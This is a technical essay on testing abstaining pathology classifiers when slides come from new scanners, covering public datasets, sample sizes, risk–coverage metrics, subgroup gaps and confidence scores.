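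The *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* has 1,243 labelled outlines of tumour and other tissue in 44 samples of dog skin, each scanned on five scanners. The researchers copied the outlines from the Aperio CS2 scans to those from the other four scanners and checked the alignment by eye. However, each pixel in the public images is 4 micrometres wide, so a nucleus spans only two or three pixels, and the data can't show how differences in fine optical detail affect a classifier.

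The researchers also removed six of the original 50 specimens because at least one scan of each had severe artefacts. This makes sense for comparing tumour outlines, but a selective classifier ought to refer those slides. A test of abstention should keep them and record what the software does with them.

Testing the source scanner on the same slides is also worthwhile. In *Mind the Gap*, Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022) held out two of the five scanners in the canine dataset, the P1000 and the GT450, and trained a network on images from the CS2 alone. Its outlines were worst on the CS2, with a mean intersection over union of 0.76 (1 is perfect overlap), compared with 0.78 on the P1000 and 0.84 on the GT450. If the team had tested the CS2 and the GT450 on different dogs, readers might naturally have attributed the GT450's higher score to easier tumours.

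### Holding out hospitals

Collections from several hospitals are usually larger and more varied than sets of rescans. They test a classifier on the combined changes that often occur in practice, but they can't isolate the scanner's effect.

Camelyon17 contains 1,000 lymph-node slides from five Dutch centres. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe how they made it in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*. They released labels for half of the slides, giving the size category of the largest tumour deposit, and outlined the tumour on 50 slides, ten per centre. When a slide was unclear, they checked a neighbouring section with an antibody stain.

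The five centres used only three scanners:

| Centre | Scanner |
|---|---|
| Radboud, Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate hospitals | 3DHISTECH Pannoramic Flash II 250, at Radboud |
| University Medical Center Utrecht | Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XR |
| LabPON, a regional laboratory | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner |

A researcher who holds out Rijnstate and trains on the rest is therefore testing the model on a new hospital but a familiar scanner. There are ten ways to hold out two of the five centres. Three of them add no new scanner to the test set, six add one, and only the combination of Utrecht and LabPON adds two.

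*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) and *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) use that last combination to test confidence scores on unseen scanners. Both the scanners and the hospitals are new, since all the Hamamatsu slides come from Utrecht and all the Philips slides from LabPON. No other split of Camelyon17 would separate the two effects, because no centre had its slides scanned on two devices. Researchers can at most train on Radboud and test on Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate to see how much performance varies between hospitals that use the same scanner. A much larger drop at Utrecht would make the scanner a more likely cause, but would not prove it.

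Even the list of centres that share a scanner is easy to get wrong. Both of these papers say that centres 0, 1 and 3 used the 3DHISTECH device, whereas *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) says that centres 0, 3 and 4 shared a scanner. If they number the centres the same way, at least one list is wrong, and anyone who copied it could train on a scanner they meant to hold out. Identifying hospitals by name is safer.

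The WILDS version of Camelyon17 cuts the 50 outlined slides into about 450,000 small tiles, half of them with tumour in the centre. Researchers train on three hospitals, use a fourth to choose between models and test on the fifth. Because the split is by hospital, the fourth and fifth may or may not have scanners absent from training. *WILDS* chose the test hospital because its tiles looked the most distinctive, and it considers staining the main source of variation, so the result doesn't estimate performance on a typical new scanner.

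Their standard network was right on 93.2% of tiles from the training hospitals, 84.9% from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports 96.6%, 78.7% and 67.3% for a later run of the same type of network. The first figure in each set is inflated because those tiles come from the same 30 slides as the training tiles and can share pixels with them. An extra experiment by the WILDS team gives a better comparison. They moved one of the ten test-hospital slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from unfamiliar images rather than difficult tissue.

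Splitting slides by patient within a hospital may also fail to keep each person's slides in one set. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) keeps the patients in its training, validation and internal test sets separate, but Litjens and colleagues assembled Camelyon17's "patients" artificially, grouping slides from one centre to represent different stages of disease. Two of these patients could therefore include slides from the same person.

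Training and test slides from different countries can also share a scanner model. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* trains on Dutch slides, some of them scanned on a NanoZoomer-XR, and tests on 114 slides from a Swedish centre. The Swedish slides belong to a larger collection that the centre scanned on several scanners, including a NanoZoomer XR, so some of the test slides may come from a scanner model used in training. Slide files usually record the scanner model, so a researcher can check each slide.

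### Competitions with hidden scanners

In MIDOG 2021, the organisers rather than the developers controlled the test data. All 300 breast cancers came from one laboratory in Utrecht, and Aubreville and colleagues assigned them to scanners at random. They used 200 for training, spread over four scanners, and 80 for the final test, with 20 on each of four scanners. Two of the test scanners, a 3DHISTECH Pannoramic 1000 and a Hamamatsu NanoZoomer 2.0RS, were absent from the training data. Participants didn't know which scanners to expect. They submitted sealed software that ran automatically on the hidden images and had only one attempt at the final test.

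Teams could learn a little about the test scanners beforehand. For about two weeks, they could submit once a day to a preliminary test with five cases from each of the same four scanners and see their overall scores. A team could have used those scores to adjust its cut-off for scanners it had never seen, although 20 cases would have been a poor guide.

The winning software reached an F1 score of 0.793 on the NanoZoomer XR (a labelled source scanner), 0.781 on the hidden 3DHISTECH scanner and 0.634 on the hidden Hamamatsu. It did worse on the hidden Hamamatsu than on the 3DHISTECH even though the training data included two other Hamamatsu models and nothing from 3DHISTECH. A laboratory shouldn't skip testing just because the software was trained on the same brand.

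The comparison between scanners is less exact than one based on rescans. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but each score comes from a different set of 20 tumours, and the 95% interval for the hidden Hamamatsu runs from 0.583 to 0.732. The labels could also affect the comparison. Two pathologists classified every candidate cell, with a third to settle disagreements, and Aubreville and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologists may have been less used to images from some of the scanners. The software was also given only a region of 2 square millimetres chosen by a pathologist, so MIDOG can't show whether a classifier would abstain on the blurred or dead tissue found elsewhere on a slide.

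### Leaving out each scanner in turn

A good result on a single held-out scanner may be luck. In leave-one-scanner-out testing, a developer with images from five scanners trains the model and sets the threshold on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each scanner has been held out once. The worst of the five results deserves as much attention as the average, because each laboratory needs the model to work on its own scanner.

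The developer has to rebuild the classifier in every round, including the colour correction and the threshold. Computing either one only once, from all five scanners, lets the target scanner influence the classifier before the test. When the images are rescans of the same slides, each round must also leave out a group of patients.

The researchers in the canine study ran a harsher version of the test, training on one scanner at a time and testing on all five. The network trained on the CS2 lost at most 0.08 in overlap on another scanner, whereas the one trained on the P1000 lost up to 0.38. The researchers suspect this is because the P1000 makes everything outside a box around the tissue pure white. A network that has seen only such images can mistake the ordinary, slightly dirty background of other scans for tissue. This would probably have mattered much less with three other scanners in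 the training set, so the two kinds of test can give very different results on the same data.

Developers often train the final product on all available scanners, so the laboratory receives a model that was not tested in any of the five rounds. Good results in those rounds support the training method, but they don't replace a test of the product on the laboratory's own scanner.

Some of the classifier's answers will differ between scans even when the scanner model stays the same, because focus and lighting vary. Comparing scans from two devices of the same model, such as the two NanoZoomer-XRs in the CHIME data, measures this variation. If 2% of slides change label between those two devices and 9% change between the old model and the new one, most of the changes are due to the new model. If 8% already change between the two devices, the classifier is unstable on almost any rescan, and buying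 another scanner of the old model would not help. Neither SCORPION nor the canine set has such a pair. A laboratory with only one old scanner can scan each slide on it twice, although this misses differences between individual devices.

### How many slides are enough

The number of tiles is a poor measure of a test's size because tiles from one slide share a patient, a stain and often the same focusing error. When the classifier gets one tile wrong, it is more likely to get others from that slide wrong too. If ρ is the correlation between errors on two tiles from the same slide, k slides carry no more information than about k/ρ independent tiles, however many tiles are cut from them. The WILDS test set has 85,054 tiles but only ten slides. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, it carries about as much information as 100 independent tiles.

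*Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that a reported score could change with a different random seed or a different set of test cases. Training the network again, as in the ten runs in WILDS, measures only the uncertainty from the seed. To estimate the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, researchers can resample whole patients at random, with replacement, and recalculate the score each time. Aubreville and colleagues did this 10,000 times with the MIDOG cases.

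For a rare error, the required number of cases follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n independent answers are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors in n answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate, e, satisfies (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − e is close to −e when e is small. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 answers without an error. Referred slides don't count as answers, so at 75% coverage the laboratory needs 400 slides. If coverage on the new scanner is only 50%, the same 400 slides give 200 answers, and the limit rises to 1.5% even with no errors.

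The public datasets are far too small for this. The table shows the upper limit on the error rate if a classifier answered every case on one scanner correctly, calculated with the exact formula and with each slide or tumour counted once.

| Data | Cases on one scanner | What else changes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCORPION* | 48 slides | Nothing | 6.1% (changed labels only) |
| Canine skin tumours | 44 samples | Nothing | 6.6% |
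| MIDOG 2021, final test | 20 tumours | The tumours, at random | 13.9% |
| Camelyon17, labelled slides from Utrecht | 100 slides | The hospital | 3.0% |
| *WILDS* test hospital | 10 slides | The hospital | 25.9% |

Scanning the same slides on more devices doesn't add patients, so SCORPION's sample size is 48 slides regardless of how many scanners are used. CHIME's 384 patients would be enough for a limit of 0.8% if the classifier answered for all of them.

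Three hundred answers is also a minimum. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the laboratory would then need about 475 answers to show a rate below 1%. Even a classifier with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of giving 300 answers without an error. A laboratory that expects a few errors should plan a larger test rather than keep adding slides until the result looks good, which gives an unsafe classifier extra chances to pass. When errors are common enough to measure directly, Rabanser and Papernot's bound on sampling error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

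Only slides with cancer count toward the sample size for a limit on missed cancers, because slides without cancer can't show how often the software misses one. To show that the software misses fewer than 1% of the cancers on which it answers, a laboratory needs it to answer on about 300 cancers and miss none. If the software answers on 75% of cancers, the test needs 400 cancers, or 2,000 slides if one in five is malignant.

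The laboratory can save work by including extra slides with cancer, as Litjens and colleagues did for Camelyon17, but unless it reweights the results, overall coverage and selective risk will differ from those in routine use. Even with that selection, only 25 of the 100 labelled Utrecht slides contain tumour. A classifier that answered on all 25 and detected every tumour could still be missing up to 11% of cancers.

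## Measuring whether abstention removes the dangerous errors

After a test, the laboratory has each slide's known diagnosis and the software's answer and confidence score. It can use these to check whether the slides it would refer are the ones the software gets wrong. It also has to check what kind of errors remain, because most standard measures weight a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

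### Reading the curves

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the slides a classifier is most confident about against coverage, the share of test slides included. At 100% coverage, this is the ordinary error rate. If wrong answers tend to have low confidence, the error rate falls as coverage decreases. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is roughly flat, and referring the least confident slides to a pathologist removes no more errors than referring the same number at random.

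An accuracy–reject curve shows the same results as a risk–coverage curve, but with accuracy on the vertical axis and the share of referred slides on the horizontal axis. A better classifier therefore has a higher accuracy–reject curve and a lower risk–coverage curve.

A single value from either curve means little without the coverage at which it was measured. *PathoJev* (2026), which presents a model that answers questions about pathology images, reports 93.2% accuracy at 50% coverage on one set of questions. A laboratory that can refer only a fifth of its slides needs the accuracy at 80% coverage, which may be much lower.

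Selective risk becomes unstable at very low coverage, since one error among ten answers moves it by ten percentage points. If the classifier gives no answers, selective risk is zero divided by zero. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of abstention in image classification, leaves this value undefined. Recording it as zero would give a perfect score to a classifier that abstains on every slide from a new scanner.

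Counting the errors that abstention catches is also useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a classifier got 34 of 1,000 images wrong. The abstention rule withheld 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, which lowered the error rate from 3.4% to 2.2%. This is an efficient use of 18 referrals, but the classifier still gave 22 of the 34 wrong answers.

### One number for a whole curve

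Researchers often want to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. The usual summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose averaging a different quantity, the generalised risk:

generalised risk = (wrong answers among answered slides) ÷ (all slides)

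Generalised risk is the chance that a slide arriving at the laboratory will get a wrong answer. In the earlier example, the classifier answered 800 of 1,000 slides and got 16 wrong, so its selective risk was 2% (16/800) and its generalised risk was 1.6% (16/1,000). The AUGRC is the average generalised risk across all levels of coverage.

Five cases are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the answers ranked third and fifth by confidence are wrong.

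| Cases answered | Latest answer | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0/1 = 0 | 0/5 = 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0/2 = 0 | 0/5 = 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 4 | Right | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 5 | Wrong | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Mean | | 0.197 | 0.16 |

If the error at rank three moves up to rank one, the mean selective risk rises from 0.197 to 0.497, while the mean generalised risk rises only from 0.16 to 0.24. AURC depends mainly on how well a classifier keeps errors out of its most confident answers, whereas AUGRC improves by the same amount for each rank an error moves down the list.

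Traub and colleagues object that AURC can give a better score to a classifier that is both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. They found this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, where a few very confident errors outweighed the better classifier's advantage. Many of the photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Pathology has plenty of ambiguous labels too, so the objection applies. But hardly any threshold would catch very confident errors, so someone should look at the slides involved individually before attributing the errors to bad labels.

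AUGRC also has a formula that separates accuracy from ranking. Let a be the accuracy without abstention, and let R be the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

AUGRC = (1 − R) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In the five cases, a is 0.6. The right answer has higher confidence in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so R is 5/6. The formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.16 because it treats the curve as continuous and starting from zero, rather than averaging five separate steps. With 1,000 slides and the same error rate, the two methods would differ by only 0.0002.

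A change in AUGRC can come from accuracy, ranking or both. On Camelyon17, Traub and colleagues report an AUGRC of 0.008 on familiar data and 0.091 under shift, using the probability of the predicted label as the confidence score. Published accuracies at the Camelyon17 test hospital vary from 67% or 70% for the standard network to about 85% in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*. At 70% accuracy, an AUGRC of 0.091 would mean that, in about 78% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence, which is a fairly useful ranking. At 85%, it would mean that the wrong answer usually had the higher confidence. Anyone who publishes an AUGRC should therefore also give the accuracy.

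### How far the ranking is from perfect

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real selective classifier with an "oracle" that gives the same answers but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy without abstention is a, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a ÷ c if c > a

The gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the real classifier's accuracy at the same coverage. In the five cases, at 60% coverage, the oracle is right on all three cases it answers and the real classifier is right on two of three, so the gap is a third. At 80% coverage, both are right on three of four, so the gap is zero. The average gap over all coverage levels equals the excess AURC, a measure from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018). Here the real classifier's AURC is 0.197 and the oracle's is 0.13, so the excess AURC is 0.067.

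For a laboratory with a fixed threshold, the gap between the classifier's selective risk and the oracle's often adds no information. If a classifier is 94% accurate across all slides and answers 80% of them, the oracle makes no errors at that coverage, so the gap equals the classifier's selective risk. The analysis is more useful for working out why a classifier falls short.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of several terms, which they group into five sources. Some slides are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would get them wrong. The real classifier may be less accurate than this ideal. Its confidence score may rank slides in the wrong order, which they measure as the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong slides to classify at a given coverage. A small test set adds sampling error. The last source combines imperfect training with differences between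 the training and test data, such as those a new scanner would introduce.

The five terms give an upper limit, not an exact breakdown. A new scanner can both lower the classifier's accuracy and disturb its ranking, so the same damage may appear in more than one term. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their terms interact. Their analysis also weights all errors equally, and they leave unequal weights to later work.

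Their evidence that the gap grows with the size of the shift comes from everyday photographs. They tested classifiers on CIFAR-10C, which adds blur, noise, JPEG compression and other damage at five levels of severity, and accuracy fell further below the oracle's as the damage increased. On Camelyon17-WILDS they tested only one shift, to an unseen hospital, and plotted the result as a curve without giving numbers. A similar trend on tissue is plausible because scanners also differ in blur and compression, but this experiment can't establish one.

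### The errors that an average hides

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 biopsies, 300 contain cancer. The software classifies 800 biopsies, including 150 of those with cancer, and abstains on the rest. It misses 12 of those 150 cancers and raises 4 false alarms. Its selective risk is 16/800, or 2%, which sounds excellent.

However, the classifier detects only 138 of the 150 cancers it doesn't refer, a sensitivity of 92%. It refers the other 150 cancers, half of the total, but only 50 of the 700 biopsies without cancer, or 7%. Its selective risk is low mostly because it answers 650 biopsies that contain no cancer and are evidently easy to classify.

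Suppose another product answers the same 800 biopsies, misses 2 cancers and raises 14 false alarms. Its selective risk is also 2%, but its sensitivity among answered cases is almost 99%. With a penalty of 10 for each missed cancer and 1 for each false alarm, the total penalty is 124 for the original product and 34 for this one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also recommends measures that can use other losses, because plain accuracy often fails when one class is much more common than another. But a weighted average doesn't show how many cancers the software referred, so it can't replace separate counts.

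A classifier can also refer benign cases more often than malignant ones. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommends a needle biopsy, recommends against one or asks a radiologist to decide. Of 3,574 malignant images, the software recommended against a biopsy for 14 and referred 708, or 20%, to a radiologist. Subtracting these from the study's totals shows that it referred about 60% of the benign images. Reporting only the overall referral rate of 31% would hide this difference.

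Tissue classifiers can lose performance just as unevenly across classes on new data. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* uses images from a different scanner to test models that grade how abnormal cells look. The standard colour model's F1 score for moderate abnormality fell from 0.71 on Aperio images to 0.39 on Hamamatsu images, and its score for severe abnormality fell from 0.44 to 0.14.

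*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) applies breast classifiers unchanged to slides from other institutions. In one public collection, the AUC for separating malignant lesions from all others fell from 0.95 to 0.85. The AUC for distinguishing harmless overgrowth of duct cells from atypical overgrowth, which raises the risk of cancer, was 0.47, no better than chance. Measuring only how well the classifiers separate malignant lesions from the rest would have missed this failure.

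### When the mix of cases changes

A new scanner often comes with new patients, and some patients are easier to diagnose than others. In the next invented example, the software is less accurate on the target scanner for both easy and hard slides. At each site, it assigns higher confidence to every easy slide than to any hard one, and among slides of the same difficulty, its confidence is unrelated to whether it is correct.

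| | Source scanner | Target scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Easy slides | 700 | 900 |
| Hard slides | 300 | 100 |
| Error rate on easy slides | 1% | 2% |
| Error rate on hard slides | 20% | 30% |
| Selective risk at 100% coverage | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The software is less reliable on every kind of slide from the target scanner, yet its accuracy–reject curve is higher there at both points, only because the target site has fewer hard slides. If the laboratory rescans the source slides on the target scanner for a paired comparison, the mix stays at 700 easy and 300 hard, and selective risk at 80% coverage rises from 3.4% to 5.5%.

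A detector's performance can differ enough between kinds of cancer that the mix in a test set affects its score. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, a tumour detector's AUC hardly changed between familiar slides and a new centre (0.975 and 0.968). But at the new centre, the AUC was 0.982 for ductal breast cancer and only about 0.89 for lobular cancer, whose cells tend to spread singly and are harder to spot. A test set with few lobular cancers would make the detector look better on any scanner.

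A classifier can also be confidently wrong about slides that show a diagnosis outside its categories. *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* describes software that tells two common types of lung cancer apart. It had low confidence on 78% of slides that showed neither type. Its confident answers on the other 22% were necessarily wrong, so the error rate would be higher at a hospital that sends the software more such slides.

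A change of cases can also affect coverage. When Sadib and colleagues applied their thyroid software unchanged to a second dataset, the share of images sent to a radiologist rose from 31% to 84%. But 38% of the new images were malignant, compared with 71% before, and the two datasets marked the nodules differently. Those differences may explain some of the increase, but nobody can say how much without repeat examinations of the same patients, the ultrasound equivalent of rescanning slides. *Cross-Domain Generalization of a CNN* has the same problem with tissue. Its classifier lost specificity when the tissue, resolution and scanner changed together, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate the causes.

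Rescans also let a laboratory compare results slide by slide. It should look first at slides that the software classified correctly or referred on the old scanner but misclassifies on the new one. These new errors can replace old ones without changing the overall selective risk, so the curves alone may not reveal them.

To plot risk as well as agreement, the laboratory needs rescans with known diagnoses. The 323 lung specimens in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* would be suitable because they all have genetic test results for EGFR. The error rate measured on them would apply only to that collection's mix of cases. A laboratory with a different mix should measure the error rate for each kind of case and weight each rate by how common that kind is among its own cases.

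### Gaps between patient groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy and still make the software less accurate for some patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more, but on one set of photographs, accuracy fell in the worst-served group. On a language task, when the classifier answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them widened from 12 to 20 percentage points.

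Abstention can lower accuracy within a group of patients when the software is often wrong about that group and confident in its wrong answers. Suppose it is right on 40 of 100 patients in a group, and that 10 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones have high confidence. If it answers only the 40 high-confidence cases, its accuracy in the group falls from 40% to 25%.

The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect tubes instead of fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not yet have been diagnosed or treated. As the classifier abstained more often, accuracy in this group sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so abstention did not reliably protect the patients who most needed the diagnosis.

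A combined curve can hide errors on slides from a new scanner. If a laboratory scans 900 slides on its old scanner and 100 on a new one, the curve will mostly reflect the old scanner. It could improve with abstention even if the classifier is confidently wrong on many of the new scans.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention. Their training method requires a group label for each training example, so developers can't use it for a scanner they have no images from. It may still help with known tissue types or patient groups.

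Later work has proposed other remedies and requirements:

- Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found the same problem in software that predicts a number. They propose that performance should improve in every subgroup as coverage falls. A laboratory can check this by drawing a separate curve for each group.
- Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing classifier to meet limits on abstention and on differences between groups. The method needs only unlabelled data, which a laboratory has as soon as it starts scanning. But the guarantee on errors depends on the original classifier's quality, which the new scanner may have reduced.
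- *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is independent of group. Equal coverage also does not imply equal accuracy.

Unequal coverage can be a sensible precaution if the software is less reliable for one group and pathologists have time to read the extra slides referred to them. However, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen existing gaps, because software tends to be uncertain about under-represented groups. Patients in those groups might also wait longer for a result. Reports should therefore give both the referral rate and the missed disease for each group.

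The choice of groups matters too. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that confidence-based abstention affects small subgroups unevenly, but researchers usually check only broad ones. A breakdown by age and sex would probably not have revealed the detector's weakness on lobular cancer.

### What to report for each scanner

A medical test needs a few separate figures for each scanner, all measured at the threshold the laboratory intends to use. The example column uses the 1,000 biopsies with 300 cancers and assumes a pathologist finds 144 of the 150 referred cancers.

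| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 800/1,000 = 80% |
| Missed cancers among answered cancers | 12/150 = 8% |
| False alarms among answered biopsies without cancer | 4/650 = 0.6% |
| Referred cancers | 150/300 = 50% |
| Referred biopsies without cancer | 50/700 = 7% |
| Cancers found by software and pathologist together | 282/300 = 94% |

The laboratory should calculate these figures separately for each patient group and important tumour type, and report the counts alongside the percentages. If the software did not classify any cancers in a group, the rate of missed cancers there is undefined, not zero.

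The combined result in the last row matters most to patients. Even if the pathologist found every referred cancer, at most 288 of the 300 cancers (96%) would be detected, because no pathologist reviews the 12 that the software missed. If pathologists reading all 1,000 biopsies would find 290, the software makes detection worse, however low its selective risk.

To fill in that row, pathologists have to read the referred slides during the test. Their usual accuracy isn't a safe substitute, because referred slides may be harder than average for people too. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) studies software that estimates the share of lung tumour cells carrying PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. Pathologists disagreed more on the slides where the software was uncertain.

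Each figure also needs an uncertainty interval. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* finds that reporting one is not yet standard practice in the field. If every biopsy in the example comes from a different patient, the 95% interval for sensitivity among cancers the classifier answered is about 87% to 95%. Prostate patients often have ten or more biopsies, and treating those as independent would make the interval too narrow.

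Resampling whole patients avoids this. For paired rescans, the laboratory should keep all of a patient's scans together and calculate the difference between scanners within each resample, so that the interval describes the change caused by the scanner. Resampling by patient requires patient identifiers. The main thyroid dataset has none, so Sadib and colleagues had to resample single images and could not rule out that several came from the same person.

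With very few patients, no method of calculation can make an estimate much more reliable. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) analyses five slides and estimates the agreement between software and human readers at 0.579. Leaving out one slide lowered the estimate to 0.537, and leaving out another raised it to 0.646.

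## Choosing the score that decides which cases are referred

A selective classifier refers the slides with the lowest confidence scores, so its safety depends on how the developer computes the score. On a new scanner, a good score is low for the slides the classifier gets wrong. If the score drops by the same amount on every slide, the laboratory can use the drop to detect that the images are unfamiliar, but not to identify which slides need a pathologist.

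### Scores from one prediction

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. If the logits are 2 for "tumour" and 0 for "no tumour", the probability of tumour is e² ÷ (e² + e⁰), or 88%. The largest probability is the confidence score, so it requires no computation beyond the prediction.

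This score measures how far an image lies from the boundary between the classes, and a new scanner can move images towards that boundary or away from it. If blur makes tumour and normal tissue look more alike, the logits move closer together and confidence falls, as it should. But if the scanner makes nuclei darker and the tumour logit rises from 2 to 4, confidence rises to 98%, whether or not the slide contains tumour.

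The maximum-probability score also assumes a decision cut-off of 50%. With a cut-off of 10%, the software labels a slide with a 12% tumour probability positive, but the score is 88%, which is the probability of the negative label. When the cut-off isn't 50%, it's safer to use the distance between the slide's log-odds and the log-odds at the cut-off.

Entropy takes all the classes into account:

H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes

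Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. It needs only one prediction per slide. With two classes, it gives the same referral order as the maximum probability, so the choice between them matters only with three or more. Suppose slide A has probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% for three grades, and slide B has 50%, 50% and 0%. If slides are ranked by maximum probability, B goes to the pathologist first because its maximum is lower, but if they are ranked by entropy, A goes first because its entropy is 0.95 and B's is 0.69. Because entropy is calculated from the same probabilities, a scanner that makes the classifier overconfident will also make entropy too low.

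### Scores from repeated predictions

Other methods make several predictions for the same image, slightly changing the network or the image each time. If the predictions differ, they are less trustworthy.

Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units. Many developers do this during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one unit. With Monte Carlo dropout, the software also does it after training, predicting perhaps 10 to 50 times per image and averaging the probabilities. If only the last layer uses dropout, the software can run the rest of the network once and repeat only the last step, which takes little computation. A new scanner raises the uncertainty if it makes the prediction depend on a few units that are sometimes off. If the scanner shifts many units in the same direction, the network may make the same mistake whichever units are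 off.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, usually five, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training and prediction both take about five times as much computing as for a single network. Training doesn't force the networks to agree on images unlike the training set, so they may disagree on a new scanner's images. But they may all have learned the same misleading cue, such as a colour that only the source scanner produces.

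Test-time augmentation runs one network on several versions of each tile, such as flipped, rotated or recoloured copies, and averages the predictions. Running the whole network on ten versions takes about ten times as long as running it on one. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* notes that the method works even with a commercial product that the laboratory can't modify. Developers usually make the same kinds of changes during training, which teaches the network to ignore them. Its predictions may then vary little across versions even if the new scanner has altered something else, such as sharpness.

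Variational inference replaces each weight in the network, normally a fixed number, with a bell curve. Training sets the centre and width of every curve. The software then draws a full set of weights from the curves and makes a prediction, typically repeating this about ten times. The curves should stay wide for weights that the training images barely constrain, so predictions should vary when a scanner's images make them depend on those weights. However, the widths are only approximate, and they depend on a setting that the developer tunes on familiar images.

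The developer still has to turn the repeated predictions into one score. Suppose one network gives a 95% probability of tumour and another gives 5%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Two networks that both give 50% have the same average and entropy, but they don't disagree. Mutual information measures disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the mean entropy of the separate predictions. It is 0.49 for the first pair and zero for the second. A score based only on disagreement would therefore accept a slide for which both networks give 50%, whereas the confidence of the averaged prediction is low for both pairs.

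### Distance from the training images

A distance-aware score falls as an image's features move away from those of the training images. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) provides one such score. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between images, which helps the network keep unusual images apart from familiar ones. A Gaussian process replaces the last layer and produces a logit and a variance in a single pass through the network. The variance grows with distance from the training features. A common approximation divides the logit by √(1 + 0.39 × variance). A logit of 3 normally gives a probability of 95%, but with a variance of 10 the probability falls to 79%.

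Distance is the score most likely to respond to a new scanner, but the classifier may still be right about an unfamiliar image. In Aubreville's mitosis detectors, the difference between the network's representations of two scanners had almost no link to how much performance fell. If a scanner adds about the same variance to every slide, SNGP shrinks all the logits by the same factor. At a fixed threshold, the software then refers far more slides but ranks them in the same order as before.

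Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, compared SNGP with an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout on six datasets of blood cells, amyloid plaques and colorectal tissue. SNGP was about as accurate as the other two on familiar images and significantly better at recognising unfamiliar ones. However, recognising unfamiliar images is easier than picking out the wrong answers among images from one new scanner.

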